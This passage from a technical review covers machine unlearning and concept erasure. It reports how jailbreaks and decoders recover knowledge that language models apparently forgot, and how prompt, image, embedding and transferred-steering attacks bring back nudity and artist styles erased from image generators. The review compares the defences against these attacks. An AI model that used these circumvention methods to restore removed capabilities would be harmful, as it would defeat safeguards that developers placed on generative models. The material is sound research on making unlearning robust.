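Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the concept with ordinary training on other text, and MEMIT is a weight-editing method related to ROME. A score of 0.98 means about two of the 200 top tokens changed. Gradient difference, DPO and RMU therefore changed the answers a lot but barely changed the vector. They also changed answers about other concepts almost as much, so part of their apparent success comes from general damage.

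Direct erasure spared the other concepts, but answers about the target still scored about half as similar to the originals as an exact copy would. One vector holds only part of what a model knows about a concept, so Hong and colleagues treat erasing it as a minimum requirement for unlearning, not as proof that the knowledge is gone. The comparison also favours direct erasure because they had selected vectors that had a strong and specific effect when damaged.

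### Jailbreaks after unlearning

Hong and colleagues tested whether the surviving vectors matter by trying several jailbreaks on ten concepts from Llama-2. Without a jailbreak, the average multiplier m on the concept vector was 2.50 in the original model and 2.14 after unlearning with gradient difference. The most effective jailbreak raised m in the unlearned model to 3.51, above the original level. In the model unlearned with DPO, jailbreaking raised m from 1.42 to 2.92. One attack, which used a language with little training data, lowered m, perhaps because the model uses other vectors in that language.

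If the vector no longer encodes the concept, raising m brings back nothing useful. Erasing the vector directly could keep scores for answers about other concepts at 0.7 to 0.8 while jailbroken answers about the target scored at or below 0.05. When the fine-tuning methods preserved other concepts this well, the target score was more than 0.4 higher. The gap on OLMo was smaller, at just over 0.1, and MEMIT sometimes did better than direct erasure there, possibly because it edits many more vectors.

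The ten concepts were unusually concentrated in their vectors, so more widely spread knowledge would be harder to erase this way. The attacks also changed only the prompt, whereas steering might reach facts stored in other vectors or in the attention layers, which the benchmark doesn't examine.

### Further tests from 2026

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that a model's activations can contain information that doesn't affect its output. The model's final step multiplies the last activation by a matrix to compute a score for every token. If changing the activation along some direction adds the same amount to every score, the token probabilities stay the same, so information encoded along that direction is missing from the output. The proof doesn't show that unlearning causes this.

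They trained a small decoder at each layer on some of the forgotten questions and tested it on others. In one case, a model unlearned with NPO gave 2004 as the year of a party, while the decoder at an earlier layer gave the correct year, 2005. They found substantial leakage with several unlearning methods on three benchmarks, including TOFU. They also propose a defence, PARS, which trains the model against such decoders. On a benchmark of news articles, PARS reduced verbatim recall after retraining by 61% compared with an earlier robust method, but reduced recall of facts by only 19%.

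Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied two-layer networks simple enough that their stored logical rules can be read from the weights. Gradient ascent and task vectors, which subtract the weight change produced by training on a rule, both left the weights for the erased rule almost unchanged. Retraining only on other rules then revived the erased rule in 46% of networks after gradient ascent and 83% after task vectors. Distillation, which trained a new network without examples of the rule, produced quite different weights, and the same retraining never revived the rule. Training on the erased rule alone always revived it, but that amounts to teaching the rule again.

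Matching the outputs of a model retrained without the data may not guarantee removal. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found that on TOFU, methods such as task vectors matched a retrained model's outputs much more closely than gradient ascent and NPO did. Yet in Kodama and colleagues' networks, task vectors left the stored rule nearly intact. The networks are tiny, so the comparison is only suggestive. On hazardous knowledge, *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that every method it tested, including its own, became less effective under strong enough steering.

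*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the search for traces by keeping Harry Potter knowledge in a separable part of the model from the start of training. With that part switched off, the model continued the opening sentence of the series with a coherent passage about a city council meeting. Someone who holds all the weights could switch the part back on, but a developer could leave it out of the published model. Steering would then have nothing to recover if none of the knowledge had spread into the rest of the network.

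## Removing concepts from image generators

Developers of image generators mostly want to remove nudity, the styles of particular artists and certain objects. Filtering the training data takes a lot of computation and only partly solved the problem for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight generator. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that retraining it on filtered images took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, the retrained version still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for an earlier version.

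Researchers have therefore tried to edit finished models or redirect them while they run. Some of these methods now block most adversarial prompts. But erased concepts have returned when an attacker supplied an image or a new embedding, or when another model started the picture.

### From noise to a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of perhaps 50 steps. A text encoder first turns the prompt into embeddings, one vector for each token. At every step, a network called the denoiser predicts the noise in the current image, and the model subtracts part of it. The text enters the denoiser through cross-attention, where each token's embedding c supplies a key and a value:

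key = W_k c, value = W_v c

Each region of the image takes in more of a token's value when it matches that token's key more closely, so "dog" can shape one part of the picture and "lake" another.

Most models also use guidance. They predict the noise with and without the prompt, written here as e(prompt) and e(no prompt), and exaggerate the difference:

guided noise = e(no prompt) + α × [e(prompt) − e(no prompt)]

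With α above 1, the prompt pulls the image harder, much as a larger steering vector pushes an activation further.

### Fine-tuning a concept away

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced, turns guidance around. It fine-tunes the denoiser so that its prediction for the unwanted concept becomes:

new e(concept) = old e(no prompt) − η × [old e(concept) − old e(no prompt)]

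Suppose the original model predicts (1, 0) without a prompt and (1, 2) for "Van Gogh". With η = 1, the new target for "Van Gogh" is (1, −2), so after training, naming the artist pushes the image away from the style. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the targets, so the developer needs only the concept's name, not example images.

The effect depends on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so it mostly erases the concept only when the prompt names it. ESD-u trains the other layers, which removes the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. This suits nudity, which models often produce unasked. But using ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style also removed parts of that style from pictures in other artists' styles.

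ESD can also degrade the images it redirects. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Set You Straight* that ESD pushes away from the concept at every step, including the early ones that establish a plausible layout. When they erased "cat", prompts for a cat often gave distorted images. Their alternative, ANT, reverses guidance only in the later steps. *CRCE* (2025) adds that ESD ignores how the target relates to other concepts. ESD may not suit newer models either, since *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that it is incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a different denoising procedure.

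Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues claimed that users could not circumvent ESD even with access to the weights. Later attacks disproved this.

### Editing the attention weights directly

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, avoid fine-tuning altogether. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) replaces the matrices W_k and W_v with new ones that minimise:

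sum over erased concepts of ‖Wc − W_old c\*‖² + sum over preserved concepts of ‖Wc − W_old c‖²

Here c\* is the embedding of a harmless substitute, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for nudity. The first sum makes the erased concept behave like its substitute, and the second keeps the listed harmless concepts unchanged. This is a least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution:

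W = (ΣW_old c\*cᵀ + ΣW_old ccᵀ)(Σccᵀ + Σccᵀ)⁻¹

In each bracket, the first sum covers erased concepts and the second covers preserved ones. Computing the edit takes less than a minute.

To see how far this scales, the researchers erased some of 1,000 artists from the model and preserved the rest, then tested it on ordinary captions. A CLIP score measures how well images match their prompts. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from a reference set, so a lower FID is better.

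| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

Erasing 100 artists hardly affected ordinary pictures, but erasing 500 ruined them.

A different embedding can still produce an erased feature. Suppose the strength of swirling brushstrokes is w · c, where c is the embedding and w = (1, 0) in the original model. "Van Gogh", at (1, 0), has a strength of 1, and a preserved artist at (0.6, 0.8) has 0.6. If UCE must reduce Van Gogh's strength to 0 and keep the other artist's at 0.6, the only solution is w = (0, 0.75). The name "Van Gogh" no longer produces the brushstrokes, but the embedding (0, 1.33), which produced none in the original model, now produces them at full strength.

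*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE can be used on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. MACE, a related method, trains a small set of added weights for each concept and can erase up to 100 concepts at once, but it doesn't work on models that generate images autoregressively.

### Prompts that bring the concept back

ESD and UCE both start from the concept's name, so an attacker can look for other words that produce the same picture. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, automated this search with UnlearnDiffAtk, which adds a few tokens to the front of a prompt and uses the unlearned model itself to choose them. A diffusion model predicts noise more accurately when the prompt fits the picture, so low error on a forbidden image indicates that the model still associates the prompt with that content.

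With this attack, Zhang and colleagues got models treated with ESD to produce nudity, Van Gogh's style and erased objects again. They needed the unlearned model's weights but not the original model to find the prompts. The attack doesn't directly change any weights, embeddings or activations, so its success shows that text input alone could still make the models produce the erased content.

### Training against adversarial prompts

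AdvUnlearn, introduced in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), includes such attacks in training. Like latent adversarial training, it searches for a successful attack, in this case a prompt that brings the concept back, and changes the weights to make it fail. This alone badly damaged ordinary images, so the loss also penalises changes to the model's output on a set of harmless prompts.

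AdvUnlearn resists attacks better when it trains the text encoder instead of the denoiser. Developers can also reuse the trained encoder in other diffusion models. In an open-weight model, however, an attacker can put the original encoder back, which would undo the defence completely because the denoiser never changed.

*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) describes TRuST, a method that edits the denoiser's cross-attention. TRuST finds the individual weights that most affect how well the model's images match the concept's name, then trains only those weights. Because the set of most influential weights changes as the model trains, TRuST selects it again after every step, whereas an earlier method, SalUn, selects its weights once.

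TRuST has two versions. One penalises the number of influential weights, and the other reduces how strongly the model's noise predictions respond to them. Both also train the model to keep drawing harmless concepts correctly. The theory behind the first version is incomplete, because a small adjustment to the weights doesn't change the count, so the count gives gradient training no direction to follow.

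Without the harmless examples, erasing "dog" also damaged pictures of cats, though not of mountains or rocks. With them, erasure did little damage to harmless concepts left out of the training set. But erasing Van Gogh's style lowered the score for other content named in the same prompts from 0.933 to 0.817. The losses were mainly in subjects such as flowers and trees, which appear in many of Van Gogh's paintings.

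### Redirecting embeddings while the model runs

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRedir*, leave the generator's weights alone. Their module checks each denoising step for unsafe content, using the prompt's embeddings, the unfinished image and the step number. If it detects a problem, it changes the embeddings of the tokens responsible:

embedding → embedding + α × (length of the embedding) × d

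Separate small networks determine the direction d, the strength α and the tokens to change. Liu and colleagues trained the networks on pairs of prompts that describe the same scene with and without the unwanted concept.

Checking the unfinished image as well as the text helps when the wording is misleading. On a set of adversarial prompts, a text-only detector detected unsafe content at 52% of steps, compared with 75% for the full detector, which uses both. The full detector caught 99.6% of the prompts in at least one step, which is enough to trigger the redirection.

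SafeRedir also did less damage to related harmless content than most of the other methods. When prompted for a nude person, a well-defended model should still draw a person. The original model drew a recognisable person 96.6% of the time. The figure was 95.6% with SafeRedir, 79.0% with ESD, 77.3% with AdvUnlearn, and 61.0% with Receler, another method based on adversarial training.

SafeRedir's module is a separate wrapper, so anyone who runs the model can leave it out. Li, Lu and colleagues make this objection to all methods that don't change the weights. SafeRedir makes sense when an attacker can only send prompts to a hosted model, as Liu and colleagues assume.

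### Replacing one concept with another

MidSteer, the method by Gaintseva and colleagues, extends the mathematics of LEACE from erasing a concept to replacing it. In image models it acts on the outputs of cross-attention. If activations have zero mean and their coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance, the edit is:

h → h + (s₂ − s₁) × (s₁ᵀh ÷ s₁ᵀs₁)

The vectors s₁ and s₂ are the covariances of the activations with the unwanted concept and its replacement, respectively. Suppose s₁ = (1, 0) for "horse" and s₂ = (0, 1) for "motorcycle". A horse activation at (3, 0) moves to (0, 3), while a motorcycle activation at (0, 3) does not move. Ordinary steering reflects activations across the boundary between the two concepts, so it also turns motorcycles into horses.

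The experiments on SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, showed this difference. On horse prompts, ordinary steering and MidSteer both raised the CLIP score for "motorcycle" from 49 to about 69. On motorcycle prompts, ordinary steering lowered that score from 71 to 53, while MidSteer left it unchanged. MidSteer also changed pictures of cows less, with an FID from the originals of 24, compared with 43 for ordinary steering.

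Replacing violence with peace is closer to a safety application. MidSteer lowered the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0, while the average score for four other concepts, including sadness and nature, fell only from 51.5 to 51.0. But the images differed greatly from the originals, with an FID of 135.

These experiments test control under ordinary prompts, not resistance to attack. A developer can build the edit into the weights, which makes it harder to remove than a wrapper around the model. But unless s₁ and s₂ are exactly at right angles, the formula has an inverse, so an attacker who worked out the edit could reverse it.

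### Comparing the defences under prompt attacks

Liu et al. and Mansi et al. each ran UnlearnDiffAtk against models that had unlearned nudity. Both comparisons include RECE, which repeats UCE-style edits to remove further embeddings that lead to the concept.

| Defence | Attack success, Liu and colleagues | Attack success, Mansi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 56.3% | 76.1% |
| UCE | 82.8% | 43.0% |
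| MACE | 62.5% | 17.6% |
| RECE | 39.1% | 65.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.7% | 21.1% |
| SafeRedir | 9.4% | – |
| TRuST, first version | – | 1.2% |

Even the ranking of defences differs between the two papers, with UCE doing worse than ESD in one and much better in the other. Differences in the test prompts, model versions and nudity detectors could all contribute, so small gaps between defences mean little. Mansi and colleagues' results for TRuST also vary, with a later test of numerical precision giving 4.9% for the same attack at standard precision. TRuST nonetheless looks strong, and it raised FID by only 0.016, compared with 1.47 for ESD, 2.06 for AdvUnlearn and 27.31 for SalUn.

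Nudity may also be easier to remove than an artistic style. When Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on Van Gogh's style, it succeeded 50% of the time against SafeRedir, 53% against AdvUnlearn and 69% against ESD. The rates for churches were lower, at 3%, 8% and 23% respectively.

Liu and colleagues then tested an adaptive attack, which also tried to evade SafeRedir's detector. It succeeded between 1.6% and 7.8% of the time, depending on how much weight it gave to evasion, while the ordinary attack reached 9.4%. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the adaptive attack was probably not a good one, and its low success rate is weaker evidence of SafeRedir's robustness than it appears.

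All these results concern prompts. The attacker may use the weights to find a prompt, but the defended model then processes that prompt normally. Mansi and colleagues likewise gave their strongest attacker full knowledge of the model but let that attacker act only through prompts. They did not test steering, but they did separately fine-tune the defended model on 349 nude images for 30 steps, which raised the share of unsafe outputs only from 0.27% to 0.38%. That is encouraging, though 30 steps is little training for an attacker.

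### Adding an image to the prompt

Many generators accept a picture along with the text, and defences built around prompts may not cover attacks made through the picture. In *REFORGE*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on six unlearned versions of Stable Diffusion. Their attacker can't see the defended model's weights and prepares the picture with a public model. The prompt names the erased concept openly. The table shows how often the concept came back with the prompt alone and with the attack image added.

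| Defence | Nudity: text | Nudity: with image | Parachute: text | Parachute: with image | Van Gogh: text | Van Gogh: with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 32% | 65% | 16% | 93% | 58% | 65% |
| UCE | 55% | 69% | 7% | 71% | 100% | 98% |
| AdvUnlearn | 5% | 63% | 4% | 58% | 15% | 21% |
| DoCo | 76% | 89% | 47% | 91% | 71% | 83% |
| MACE | 24% | 15% | 7% | 11% | 83% | 83% |
| ConceptPrune | 95% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

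The effect of the input is clearest with AdvUnlearn. It blocked nearly all the nudity prompts, and the three attacks that changed only the text succeeded even less often than the plain prompts. Adding an image raised the success rate to 63%. This is probably partly because AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, while the image goes to a denoiser that retains the concept. The location of the edit can't be the whole explanation, though, because ESD changes the denoiser and did no better.

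MACE held up well against attacks that tried to recover images of nudity and parachutes, but it failed on Van Gogh even without an attack. It also did badly against UnlearnDiffAtk in Liu and colleagues' tests. None of the six methods was reliable across concepts and attacks.

Some of the returning content may come from the attacker. Each attack image started from a picture that showed the concept. The researchers reduced this picture to coarse strokes, then adjusted it to resemble the original more closely. A model could copy part of that picture without retaining the concept. The Van Gogh test used only 48 prompts, so AdvUnlearn's rise from 15% to 21% amounts to three more images.

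### Does the concept remain in the denoiser?

An attacker who can supply embeddings directly doesn't need a prompt. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) learned a new embedding from example images of an erased concept, without changing the model's weights, and brought back concepts that ESD and UCE had removed. The example images supply some information about the concept, but the unchanged denoiser still generated the new images, so much of its ability to depict the concept must have survived. This result contradicts ESD's original claim about users with access to the weights more directly than the prompt attacks do.

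*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) tested the denoiser another way, by having the original model perform the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finish the picture. With UCE, Van Gogh's style returned after only 5 original-model steps. Erased concepts also returned with RECE after 5 steps and with STEREO after 10, although both had resisted adversarial prompts much better than UCE and ESD. Resistance to adversarial prompts is therefore poor evidence that a concept has been removed.

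This test needs the original model, so it is more useful for diagnosis than as an attack. The erased model also starts from a partly finished picture, which may already contain some of what the test is meant to detect, because the early steps fix the layout.

Mansi and colleagues switched off the concept neurons their method had identified in ordinary Stable Diffusion. The model still drew dogs after they switched off all 14 neurons for "dog". Switching off 23 neurons for Van Gogh removed the style but also damaged unrelated pictures. They concluded that information about a concept like "dog" is spread across the network. This would explain why editing one component often leaves the model another way to produce the concept, as happened with unlearned facts in language models.

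All three tests check for the erased concept in the images a model generates. They don't locate it in the denoiser's activations, so they can't show whether an attacker could restore it by removing a single direction, as is possible with RMU.

### Directions shared across models

Attackers may not have to find their steering direction in the model they attack. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) computed a safety direction in a language model and used it to steer image generators. The direction was a difference in means over 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. They transferred it using a map from the language model's activations to those of the generator's text encoder. They learned this map from 27,000 harmless texts, so the generator never had to process an unsafe prompt.

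The table gives results for a direction from Llama-3.1 8B, with two kinds of map. The first is close to a pure rotation, and the second is a general linear map that can also stretch the space.

| | Flux1-Schnell: unsafe images | Flux1-Schnell: FID | Z-Image-Turbo: unsafe images | Z-Image-Turbo: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.7% | 29.2 | 30.4% | 31.7 |
| Random direction | 28.1% | 31.8 | 17.1% | 45.8 |
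| Direction from the generator itself | 8.5% | 35.3 | 9.1% | 42.1 |
| Transferred, rotation | 3.8% | 34.4 | 0.2% | 73.5 |
| Transferred, general linear map | 11.0% | 35.5 | 10.5% | 42.2 |

On Flux1-Schnell, the rotated direction worked better than the generator's own, with no greater loss of image quality. A random direction barely helped, so the rotated one must carry information about safety. The evidence from Z-Image-Turbo is less clear, because a random direction nearly halved unsafe output there, and the near-perfect unsafe output rate of 0.2% came with badly degraded images.

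An attacker could use the same mathematics to increase unsafe output just by reversing the sign. In a test on the video generator Wan2.2, about 75% of outputs were unsafe at the most negative strength and about 7% at the most positive. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is dual-use.

They did not test their direction on a generator with an erased concept. It changes the text encoder's output, so against ESD or UCE it would be another attack through embeddings, and such attacks have already defeated both methods. But it would have to point towards the specific erased concept, and a general direction for unsafe content might be too broad.

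Transferred directions could also help an attacker get past DDO's decoys. The decoys already look vulnerable to a direction taken from a similar public model, and an attacker who used harmless texts to learn a map between the two models might not need them to be similar.
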